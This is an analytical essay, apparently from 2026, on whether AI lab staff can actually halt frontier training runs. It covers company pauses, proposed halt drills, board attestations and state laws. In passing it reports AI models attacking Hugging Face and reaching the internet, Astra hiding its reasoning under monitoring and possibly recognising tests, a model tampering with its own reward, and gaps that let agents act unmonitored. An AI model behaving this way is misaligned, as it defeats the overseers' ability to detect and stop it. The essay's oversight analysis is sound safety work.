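OpenAI built Astra with its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Leaving that many chips idle for two weeks would waste about 34 million chip-hours, which would cost OpenAI roughly $67 million at an invented price of $2 per chip-hour. The actual loss was probably smaller, because smaller training runs continued during the hold and OpenAI could use some of the chips for other work.

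Besides leaving chips idle, a delay may let competitors catch up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei announced other measures the same day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay alone. But if investors reward companies for caution, a halt is weaker evidence that a company's leaders will put safety ahead of money.

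Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the November delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that their model probably understates this effect slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run without stopping its research. Staff can presumably keep improving their methods before the run starts in January.

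Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. The same forecasters expect that rule to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic follows it throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. By the forecasters' figures, the rule would still postpone full automation several times as long as the six-week delay would.

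The two-to-three-day estimate measures neither what Anthropic gave up nor the benefit Amodei had in mind, which was better security and alignment in the next model. That model could reach customers six weeks late even if the delay does almost nothing to postpone dangerous AI. But if research can continue almost as before, the company gives up less than it would by stopping everything for six weeks.

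### Whether the work restarted too soon

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model it was training reached the internet. OpenAI has not said that this model came from the same run. But one purpose of the August changes was to keep models in training off the internet, and Kahn concluded that the changes had been insufficient.

It would be unfair to blame OpenAI only because things went wrong after it restarted, since it had checked its defences first. It had also written a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the work was safe), which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Before the October restart, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's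 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But it had also tested its defences against attack during the earlier pause, so passing such a test does not guarantee that they will hold.

The hold on Astra's release lasted 27 days. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that OpenAI appeared to be putting performance and profit first. The office noted that OpenAI had called Astra "less monitorable" and had disclosed signs that the model hid its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored.

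OpenAI had concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and called it the company's most aligned model to date. OpenAI had run a test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is a large improvement, but it may be partly because Astra recognised the test, if Astra behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched.

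Anthropic's account contains better evidence that its pauses would last. The company required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it could be used in training again. Teams moved to security work also had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer. Conditions set in advance make an early restart harder to excuse. But outsiders have not seen the criteria and cannot tell whether managers relaxed them.

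### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but they usually can't see whether it is training one. Even the length of a release delay is hard to measure. OpenAI had not announced a date for Astra before it announced the delay, so nobody outside the company knows how long the release was delayed. Similarly, only Anthropic knows when it would have started pretraining its next model.

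A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which may be the best outside confirmation of any of these halts. The statement confirms that OpenAI told the government what it told the public, but it doesn't show which work stopped.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request, but their review covered only 7 to 13 July, before OpenAI had discovered the attack and stopped anything. In a separate review, they found flaws that could have let AI agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes when BNN Bloomberg reported this in October. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on a review of its own incidents.

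News coverage adds little independent confirmation because most articles rely on the companies' posts. The companies also choose when to publish. Anthropic disclosed the February rollback about six months later, in a post about its response to the July incidents. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't disclose this for 22 days, during which an outsider would reasonably have believed that its most capable models were still on hold.

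The public record shows no override of these halts, which is weak evidence that there were none. Neither company has said whether anyone wanted a pause to start sooner or last longer. In its 1 September post on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI did not mention what its Safety Advisory Group had recommended. If the group had asked for another month and leadership had refused, outsiders would have seen the same post and the same release date.

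### Signals that staff missed

Both companies have admitted that they could have acted sooner in some cases. These admissions are useful because companies have little reason to volunteer them. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

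The main part of the attack began on 8 July. An internal tool raised an alert 11 days later, on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible and moved to shut them down. OpenAI had not been monitoring all the training and test runs in which models used tools, so a halt right would have been of little use to staff who did not know about the attack.

OpenAI's phrase "early signals" leaves open whether anyone saw them at the time. Better monitoring might have been enough if the signals sat unread in a log, but it would not have helped if an engineer saw them and decided not to raise the matter, or raised it and got no answer.

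In September, OpenAI noticed a problem much faster than before, but its method of stopping the run proved unreliable. Its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. If it applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner. Because OpenAI disclosed this failure itself, outsiders have more reason to believe its account of the parts that worked.

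Anthropic admitted that its automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but that in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Nobody overrode a halt in these cases, because the monitors have no halt right and the reviewers never ordered a halt. The reviewers' mistake resembles the Macondo crew's decision to explain away a worrying pressure reading.

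These mistakes could have had serious effects. To see what flawed environments do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 of them. In simulations, that model attacked computer systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the public Anthropic models the company tested misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic suspects that the flawed environments it failed to remove may have contributed to its July incidents.

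Anthropic has not said how many valid flags its reviewers dismissed. It had admitted that by spring its staff could not keep up with the flawed environments, and tired reviewers with a long queue may be quick to dismiss a warning. A wrongly dismissed flag also distorts the record, because it is recorded as a false alarm instead of a missed danger. If 20 of 100 flags are valid and reviewers dismiss half of those, a company that counts only accepted flags will report that it dealt with all ten dangers and omit the other ten.

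The April freeze also suggests that Anthropic missed earlier chances to halt. Over 10% of the environments in use had problems, so the company had presumably been training models in some of the faulty ones before the freeze. Many of those problems would not have justified stopping a run, but Anthropic might have found the worst ones sooner if it had paused earlier.

### What the halts prove

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign, according to Axios. There is a good case for that view. OpenAI delayed its largest run while rivals were close behind, and in September it abandoned training of the affected model and planned a new run. Anthropic delayed its next model even though no incident had forced it to. If these companies' leaders would never accept a costly delay, at least some of these halts would probably not have happened.

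Critics reply that the companies acted only when they chose to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer pauses a good first step but asked for predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wanted companies to act next time before a loss of control. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to look careful.

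The critics are right that a pause executives order after a public incident is little evidence of whether a less senior person could have ordered one beforehand. By August, OpenAI's leaders had an attack to explain and a public letter from AI company employees to answer. An engineer who wanted to stop the same tests in early July could have pointed only to some odd signals, and might have had to persuade a manager who was waiting for the results.

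A small calculation shows how much each side's argument should count. Suppose an outsider starts with three equally likely possibilities:

- Leaders accept costly halts, and staff can impose them.
- Leaders accept costly halts, but staff can't impose them.
- Leaders don't accept costly halts, whoever orders them.

A halt right is real only if staff can impose a halt and leaders will accept a costly one. Suppose an outsider starts by giving equal probability to three possibilities: the halt right is real, leaders accept costly halts but staff can't impose them, or leaders don't accept costly halts. Suppose also that the chance of seeing pauses ordered from the top, like those of 2026, is 80% under each of the first two possibilities and 10% under the third. After seeing such pauses, the outsider should revise the three probabilities to about 47%, 47% and 6%. Confidence that the halt right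 is real rises from 33% to 47% because the third possibility is now unlikely. But more pauses of the same kind could never raise it above 50%, since they are equally likely whether or not staff can impose a halt.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because leaders who stop work themselves may be less likely to punish an engineer for doing the same. Staff who saw OpenAI hold back its largest run have some reason to expect support if they halt work. But they could also conclude that executives decide about large runs and that an engineer's job is to send those executives a report.

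Staff may have influenced the pauses without having a halt right. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. A company that depends on a few hundred hard-to-replace researchers has to take their views seriously. But the threat of resignations takes weeks to work, and an engineer who sees something alarming in a run needs to be able to stop it immediately.

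## Testing a halt right with drills

A developer can test whether its engineers would stop a run, without waiting for a real emergency, by holding a halt drill. The drill stages a situation in which someone ought to halt work, and the developer records whether anyone does and how quickly. Executives probably approved most of the pauses of 2026, so those pauses are weak evidence of whether junior staff would halt work. In a drill, the organisers can leave the decision to someone junior and have someone senior argue against stopping.

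### What a drill can test

Staff may be unable to stop a run even when everyone agrees to stop it. The command may miss some of the chips or fail altogether, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September. The run also has to restart properly from a saved copy, because engineers who fear losing a week's work have a reason not to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects all the research jobs in which the company's models produce output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. OpenAI built the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. A drill could test these claims, including by deliberately switching the system off.

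A drill can also test whether an alarm reaches the right people in time. A 35-second stop is little use if it takes four hours to find someone who can order it. The cause of the delay might be easy to fix, such as a muted phone or an engineer on duty who gets the message but lacks permission to stop that particular run.

It is much harder to test whether a junior person will stop costly work while someone senior wants it to continue. Fast systems and accurate duty rosters are almost no evidence that they will, and outsiders know least about this part of a halt right.

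Developers can choose between several kinds of drill. In a discussion exercise, staff talk through an imagined emergency. In an announced live drill, they stop a real run at a time they know in advance. In an unannounced live drill, they receive what looks like a real alarm.

| Type of drill | Can staff stop and restart the run? | Does the alarm reach the right people in time? | Will a junior person stop costly work under pressure? |
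|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | No test, though it may reveal that nobody knows how | Finds gaps in the plan, but not delays | Shows only what people expect to do |
| Announced live drill | Good test | Flattering, because everyone is waiting for the call | Poor test, because everyone knows the right answer |
| Unannounced live drill | Good test | Good test | Good test if the drill includes pressure and people believe it |

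A discussion exercise takes an afternoon and may uncover serious confusion, such as two managers who each think the other has to approve a halt. An announced drill is enough to test the stop command, since software behaves the same whether or not people expect the test. Neither is much use for testing willingness to halt, because people are bad at predicting how they will respond to an order from someone with authority.

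### Nurses and a dangerous order

*An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling et al., 1966) reports what was in effect an unannounced drill. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on evening duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, promising to sign the order when he arrived a few minutes later. The nurses had never heard of him, hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone, and the label on the box gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the capsules, which were harmless, and an observer stopped them before they reached the patient.

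The researchers also described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students and asked what they would do. Ten of the nurses and all the students, 94% of the group, said they would not give the drug, but 95% of those who actually received the call obeyed. A developer that asked its engineers in a meeting whether they would stop a dangerous run could get an equally misleading answer.

About half of the nurses who obeyed said afterwards that they had noticed the dose limit. The others had apparently missed it, so the experiment measured both whether nurses noticed the danger and whether they would act on it.

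Rank and Jacobson (1977) got the opposite result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*. Their caller ordered an obvious overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and used the name of a doctor at the hospital. The nurses could also talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 nurses were ready to give the drug.

Rank and Jacobson changed several conditions at once, so their result doesn't show which of them mattered. A familiar doctor's name should, if anything, have made the nurses more willing to obey, so the difference probably came from knowing the drug or being able to consult colleagues. Nurses may also have become more assertive in the eleven years between the studies.

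The psychologist Stanley Milgram had already found that people can be much more likely to disobey an order when they see colleagues refuse. In the standard version of his obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and about two-thirds continued to the strongest. In another version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and only four of the 40 real participants went on to the end.

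These experiments suggest that some drills are much easier to pass than others. Five engineers meeting in a conference room to discuss a well-known type of fault are like Rank and Jacobson's nurses. An engineer alone on a night shift, looking at behaviour that nobody has seen in a model before, is more like the nurse with the box of Astroten. A developer that runs only the first kind of drill will probably overestimate how likely its staff are to call a halt.

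### Doctors who challenge a senior's mistake

More recent experiments have used simulated operations, in which an actor or instructor plays a senior doctor who makes a mistake. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to a surgeon who either encouraged them to speak up or discouraged them from doing so. The surgeon later told them to do something plainly wrong. 23 of the 28 students he had encouraged (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of the 27 he had discouraged (30%).

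Medical students have less experience and less standing than most engineers at an AI developer, so the exact percentages may not apply to engineers. But a few minutes of one senior person's behaviour made a very large difference. If the same is true of engineers, a drill's result depends heavily on which team leader is on duty, so a developer should test teams under several leaders.

The effect of training is less certain. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anaesthesia trainees a method for questioning superiors, and the trainees challenged senior doctors more often in a second simulation than in the first. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from guessing what the researchers were looking for.

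Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a stronger test in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*. They randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulation with three occasions to object. The difference in speaking up between those who had already attended the workshop and those who had not was not statistically significant. In discussions afterwards, the doctors said they had held back because they were unsure about the problem, respected the other person's experience or feared the consequences. Knowing the other person and being able to get a second opinion made it easier to speak.

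An AI developer gives outsiders little reason for confidence by reporting that every engineer has taken a course on halting work. Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether an engineer can reach a second person within a few minutes and how team leaders respond to objections on ordinary days.

### What developers promised

OpenAI promised safety drills in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. Its Safety Advisory Group was to call for them, with a recommended minimum of one a year, but the company's leadership had the final decision. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to explore how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". The second aim is close to testing whether a junior person would stop costly work.

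In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would "deprioritize safety drills" and turn to a "more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards, which means attacking them to find flaws. Continuous testing can catch flaws sooner than an annual drill. But red-teaming tests whether safeguards hold against an attacker or a misbehaving model, so it doesn't show whether an engineer would stop a run that a vice-president wanted to finish.

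OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for assessing an incident's severity, notifying the right teams and investigating the cause. OpenAI may also review an incident afterwards to record what it learned. The framework doesn't appear to commit the company to practising the plan.

Anthropic made a more specific promise in May 2025, in version 2.2 of its policy. It said it would develop procedures for three kinds of incident and run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. The three were a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe flaw in a released model's safeguards. Anthropic also promised to prepare people inside the company for possible pauses.

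The item on exercises is not among the eight governance measures Anthropic lists in version 3.4. Its removal isn't recorded in the change log, where Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate summary. The item probably disappeared in that rewrite, since the notes on later versions don't cover exercises.

Dropping the training scenario makes some sense, since version 3.0 also ended the promise to pause at those thresholds. But the other two kinds of incident can still happen, and Anthropic still reserves the right to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the measures for keeping Anthropic physically able to pause were gone, and worried that the company would no longer be prepared to do it. Anthropic later paused some of its training environments for weeks, so it can evidently stop at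 least some work, but it might still be slow to stop a run outside working hours.

The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's main safety goals as of 19 October 2026, contains no successor to the promise. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, which would make drills easier to measure. It has also published results of other safety tests, including one in which its automated attacks on its own bioweapon filters matched or beat the best attack by human contestants in all 24 comparisons.

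Neither company appears to have published the result of a halt drill or confirmed that one took place, though they may have run some privately. Anthropic's promise to run exercises was firm for at least nine months, so an outside reviewer could ask for the dates and notes.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced a rule in August 2026 that a drill could test against a fixed time limit. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model, and any use of Astra with tools.

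Under the rule, staff who are still unsure after half an hour are supposed to pause, so anyone who wants to continue has to prove that the danger isn't real.

OpenAI also aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring first detecting the activity. The two periods and Control Room's 35 seconds add up to just over an hour, during which a model that had broken out could keep running without anyone missing a target. A capable model could do considerable damage in that time, so a developer could meet this standard and still stop the model too late.

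It is less clear who has to act. The rule makes three teams responsible for pausing, and one of them, research, presumably wants the run to continue. OpenAI has not explained what happens if security wants to pause and research is sure the alert is false. Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's post leaves the decision to the teams. If the pause is now automatic, a drill should test whether anyone cancels it.

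OpenAI could stage an alert like the one on 20 September to test whether it can now stop a run in time. Fortune reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool, so the same drill might suit Anthropic too.

### A drill in full

The following proposed design tests all three things at once. It is based on the nurse experiments and OpenAI's rule, and no developer is known to have used it.

In this scenario, the drill takes place during a real reinforcement-learning run on 5,000 chips. At a random time, a security engineer adds false records to the run's logs that appear to show the model probing the edge of its test environment and then connecting once to an outside server. The evidence is ambiguous enough that nobody could honestly rule out a breach in half an hour. The monitoring system raises an alert and pages the people on duty, including an engineer with less than two years at the company.

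Four people know about the drill: the security engineer, an outside observer, a senior researcher who will apply the pressure, and a board member who has approved the plan. The engineer on duty, the engineer's manager and the chief executive don't know. The observer uses a code phrase to end the drill at once if a real emergency begins or if someone is about to warn customers or the government.

Ten minutes after the alert, the senior researcher calls the engineer to press for the run to continue. The researcher says that the team needs the results by Friday, that the last three alerts like this one were false, and that stopping now would waste two days of work. If the engineer still wants to stop, the researcher asks for another two hours. If the engineer pauses the run, the researcher asks an hour later for a restart, although the security check is unfinished. The script contains no threats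 because real pressure at work seldom involves any.

**Measures.** The observer takes the times directly from the computer logs and compares them with standards fixed in advance.

| What the observer measures | Standard for a pass |
|---|---|
| Time from the first false record to the alert | 30 minutes |
| Time from the alert to an order to pause | 30 minutes |
| Time from the order to the model's last output | 35 seconds |
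| When the run restarts | Not until someone has finished the security check |
| State of the run after the restart | Continues correctly from the latest saved copy |

The observer should report each result separately, since a slow alert and a timid engineer need different fixes. The observer also records who gave the order and whether the engineer asked a colleague for help. Before revealing the drill, the observer asks everyone involved what they thought was happening, so that readers know how many suspected a test.

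An outside observer chooses the date and the team for the drill, because a manager might pick the most confident engineer on a quiet afternoon. The independent evaluators that Anthropic has committed to embedding inside the company would be well placed to do this.

The developer announces at the start of the year how many drills it will run, and at the end of the year publishes every result, including failures and drills the observer had to abandon. After retiring a scenario, the developer publishes a description of it, leaving out participants' names and any details that would help an attacker. The observer publishes a separate statement that the developer can't edit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and that documentation could include drill results.

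Some drills should leave out the senior researcher's calls. If engineers pause the run in nine of ten drills without the calls but only four of ten with them, the pressure from the calls is probably the reason. If the calls made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur only about 3% of the time.

### How many drills are enough

One successful drill is encouraging, but it might be luck. If staff would stop the work in a fraction p of such drills, and the drills are independent, the chance that they pass all n of them is pⁿ. The lowest success rate that the results support with 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect record only 5% of the time:

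pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If staff pass ten drills out of ten, the results support a success rate of at least 74% (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74), because staff with a lower rate would pass all ten less than 5% of the time. Three passes out of three support a rate of only 37% or more, so the staff could still fail most of the time.

| Result | Success rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 passes out of 3 | At least 37% |
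| 5 passes out of 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 passes out of 10 | At least 74% |
| 9 passes out of 10 | At least 61% |
| 29 passes out of 29 | At least 90% |

At one drill a year, the frequency in OpenAI's 2023 framework, a developer would need ten years of perfect results to support the 74% figure. By then its staff and models would have changed completely. Annual drills are therefore too rare to measure how often staff would stop, though they may be good practice.

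These figures apply only to occasions like the ones in the drills. Ten drills with one confident team are not ten independent tests of the company, so the observer should draw teams at random. Even then, a team that always fails could go unnoticed in the company-wide figure. Because the drill starts with an alert, even a perfect record is no evidence that anyone would notice a danger the monitoring missed.

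### Objections to drills

Cost is the most obvious objection to drills, though they would cost little compared with the billions of dollars that AI companies spend on computing. At the invented price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, stopping 5,000 chips for two hours costs $20,000, and ten such drills cost $200,000 plus staff time. Stopping a run of 100,000 chips for the same time would cost $400,000.

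Longer halts may also waste less computing than they seem to. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A two-hour drill is too short to move much work, so most of the halted chips would probably sit idle.

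Drills can provide good evidence that people would invoke the halt right and that the work would stop, but only weak evidence that a costly halt would hold, because no developer is likely to stage a three-week halt of its most important model.

People may also recognise a drill, and stop the run because they know that somebody is watching. Suppose they recognise it with probability r and always stop when they do, and would stop with probability q if they thought the danger was real. Then

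P(pass) = r + (1 − r) × q

Suppose q, the chance of a pass when participants don't recognise the drill, is 80% at a developer with a real halt right and 5% at one with a nominal right. If nobody recognises the drill, a pass is 16 times as likely at the first developer. If half of the participants recognise it, and they always pass, the chances of a pass rise to 90% and 52.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.7.

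A failed drill is still just as informative when some participants recognise it. A team fails only if it believes the emergency is real and carries on, so if half of participants recognise the drill, the chance of failure is 47.5% with a nominal right and 10% with a genuine one. Failure is therefore 4.75 times as likely with a nominal right, the same ratio as if nobody had recognised the drill. Outsiders should give less weight to good results if many participants suspected a test, but full weight to bad results.

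Staff are more likely to recognize a drill when drills are frequent. If a team has two serious alerts a year and the developer adds ten drills, five out of six alarms will be drills. The team would then have good reason to suspect a drill every time, and might respond slowly to a real breach. The developer can avoid this by spreading the ten drills over ten teams and requiring staff to treat every alarm as real until the observer tells them otherwise.

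Staff may also rehearse for the drills. Rehearsal helps them stop the run and reach people quickly, since an engineer who has restarted a run five times will do it faster in an emergency. But it makes the drills a worse test of willingness, because staff can learn to resist one scripted phone call without becoming any more willing to defy their own manager. The observer should write a new script for each drill, changing who applies the pressure and what they say. Some scripts should include an alert that staff can prove false within half an hour, so that a team can't pass every drill by stopping automatically.

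Drills can also damage trust. Hofling's nurses had not agreed to be tested, and it must have been unpleasant to learn that they had been about to give a patient an overdose. Engineers who feel tricked might become wary of the safety team, or assume that managers will use the results against them. Some might then stay silent in a real emergency.

The developer can reduce this risk by asking staff at the start of the year to consent to drills, without telling them the dates. It should explain each drill to the participants the same day, keep individual results out of performance reviews, and thank anyone who stopped the run. The senior researcher who applied the pressure should apologise first. Three months later, the observer should ask the engineer privately whether stopping the run had caused any trouble at work.

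## Board statements and outside reviews

Outsiders would learn about halt drills, overrides and the number of halts mostly from the developer, so someone has to vouch that the published record is true and complete. A board can attest to this, and an outside reviewer can check the underlying records.

### What a signature adds

The value of an attestation depends on who signs it, exactly what they attest to, what evidence they examined, and what consequences they face if it is false. Attestations differ from press statements and auditors' opinions in these four ways.

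| | Press statement | Attestation | Auditor's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Often nobody by name | Named directors or officers | An outside firm |
| What it states | Whatever the company chooses | A specific fact about the company | Whether the company's own account is fair, judged by a fixed standard |
| Evidence | Usually unstated | Records the signers say they examined | Tests the auditor carried out |
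| Penalty if false | Mainly embarrassment | Depends on the law, and can be personal | Lawsuits, fines or loss of a licence |

By this test, most of what Anthropic and OpenAI published about their 2026 pauses was closer to a press statement, because nobody signed to confirm that the facts were accurate.

The wording matters as much as the signature. A board could attest that "staff may raise concerns at any time". This would be true at almost any company with email, including one where executives ignored every concern, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. A useful attestation might read like this invented one:

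*In 2026, staff ordered 14 halts of runs using more than 1,000 chips. Work stopped in all 14 cases. Executives restarted two runs before the safety review had finished. Staff failed two of ten halt drills. We examined the restart logs for all 14 halts and the observer's notes from every drill.*

If any of these sentences were false, a log or an employee could show it. If a company's halt right existed in name only, its board would have to publish embarrassing numbers, sign a false statement, or refuse to sign.

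### Officers' signatures under Sarbanes-Oxley

The largest experiment with signed statements began in 2002, when the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully.

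Some researchers tested whether investors found the signatures informative. In the summer of 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top officers of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant market reaction to the certifications. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that shares in about 40 bank holding companies rose. The difference may be because banks are hard for outsiders to assess. If so, a signature could be more informative at an AI developer, where outsiders can see even less.

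*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examines company accounts from 1987 to 2005. Managers can inflate profits by adjusting accounting estimates or by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies did less of the first and more of the second. The Act contained many other reforms and followed a series of scandals, so the study can't isolate the effect of signatures. But it suggests that managers who have to sign for one number may switch to methods the signature doesn't cover.

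Signed statements about controls are the closest parallel to a halt right, because a control also has to work when someone needs it. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies that later corrected their accounts and traced the errors to weak controls. Management had reported the weaknesses at the time in only a minority of cases. The sample includes only companies that had to correct their accounts, so it doesn't show how often such statements are false in general.

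Having to certify the accounts of HealthSouth, an American hospital company, seems to have put pressure on its finance chief, Weston Smith, who knew the details. He balked at certifying false accounts in August 2002, gave in, and went to prosecutors the following March. He and several other former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to a fraud of about $2.7 billion. It was much harder to hold the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, responsible for the accounts he had certified. He argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

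Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its officers will have to certify its periodic reports. The certifications would cover any material falsehood about halts in those reports, but they don't require the company to report halts.

### Audits of stop-work authority offshore

After Deepwater Horizon, US offshore regulators demanded more than a signature. Since 2013, federal rules have required every operator to have a stop-work procedure, train workers in it and protect them from reprisals. Whoever decides that work may resume must record the decision in writing. Accredited outside auditors must examine the operator's whole safety system at least every three years, and the operator sends their findings to the regulator.

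The written decision to resume is the most useful part for an AI developer to copy. If an auditor finds that a job stopped at 2:00 and restarted at 2:10, the record should show who allowed the restart and why. The auditor needs that evidence to detect an override.

The audits are weaker evidence, because a company whose halt right exists only on paper could also pass checks of its procedures and training records. Three years between audits is also a long time for an AI developer, which might replace its leading model several times in that period.

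### Reports to the board and the public

Anthropic updates its board quarterly on suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including reports that the company could not substantiate. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may provide public notice".

The word "may" is weaker than the language in the May 2025 version of the policy, where Anthropic said it would periodically release information on internal reports of possible noncompliance. Anthropic set no schedule and could have met that promise to the public with a single sentence a year, but the current version contains no equivalent.

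In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four failures to follow its policy, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. A year later, it told METR that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage by its models or to the safeguards against it. That answer covers only one subject. A lack of reports is also as ambiguous as a lack of halts, because noncompliance may have gone unreported.

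In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed both Anthropic's decision to publish its reporting procedure and its commitment to monitor how well the procedure works. But AIWI believed no AI company had yet published figures on how staff use such a procedure and what happens to those who do.

Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year. It made the same promise in the May 2025 version of its policy, so at least one review should have happened by now, but its log of updates up to May 2026 lists no result. It may have commissioned a review and kept the findings private, since it never promised to publish them.

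Even a published result would have limited value here, because the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received the staff's feedback before they approved a Risk Report, but would not assess whether they should have stopped a training run after reading that feedback.

### What California and New York require

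California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks or about catastrophic risk from their models. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The company pays this penalty, and no officer has to sign anything. The fine is also small compared with the cost of a halt. At the hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle costs $1 million every five hours, so a company that cared only about money would risk the fine rather than lose a day of training. Damage to its reputation would probably deter it more than the fine.

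SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must share these reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. But the rule may not cover an engineer whose job isn't to assess or manage those risks, or an objection raised in a meeting but never filed as a report.

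New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, prohibits materially false or misleading statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not appear to require developers to brief directors on staff reports.

Neither law requires a developer to say how often anyone halted work, so a developer can avoid the risk of making a false statement by not reporting on halts at all.

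### Proposals for outside review

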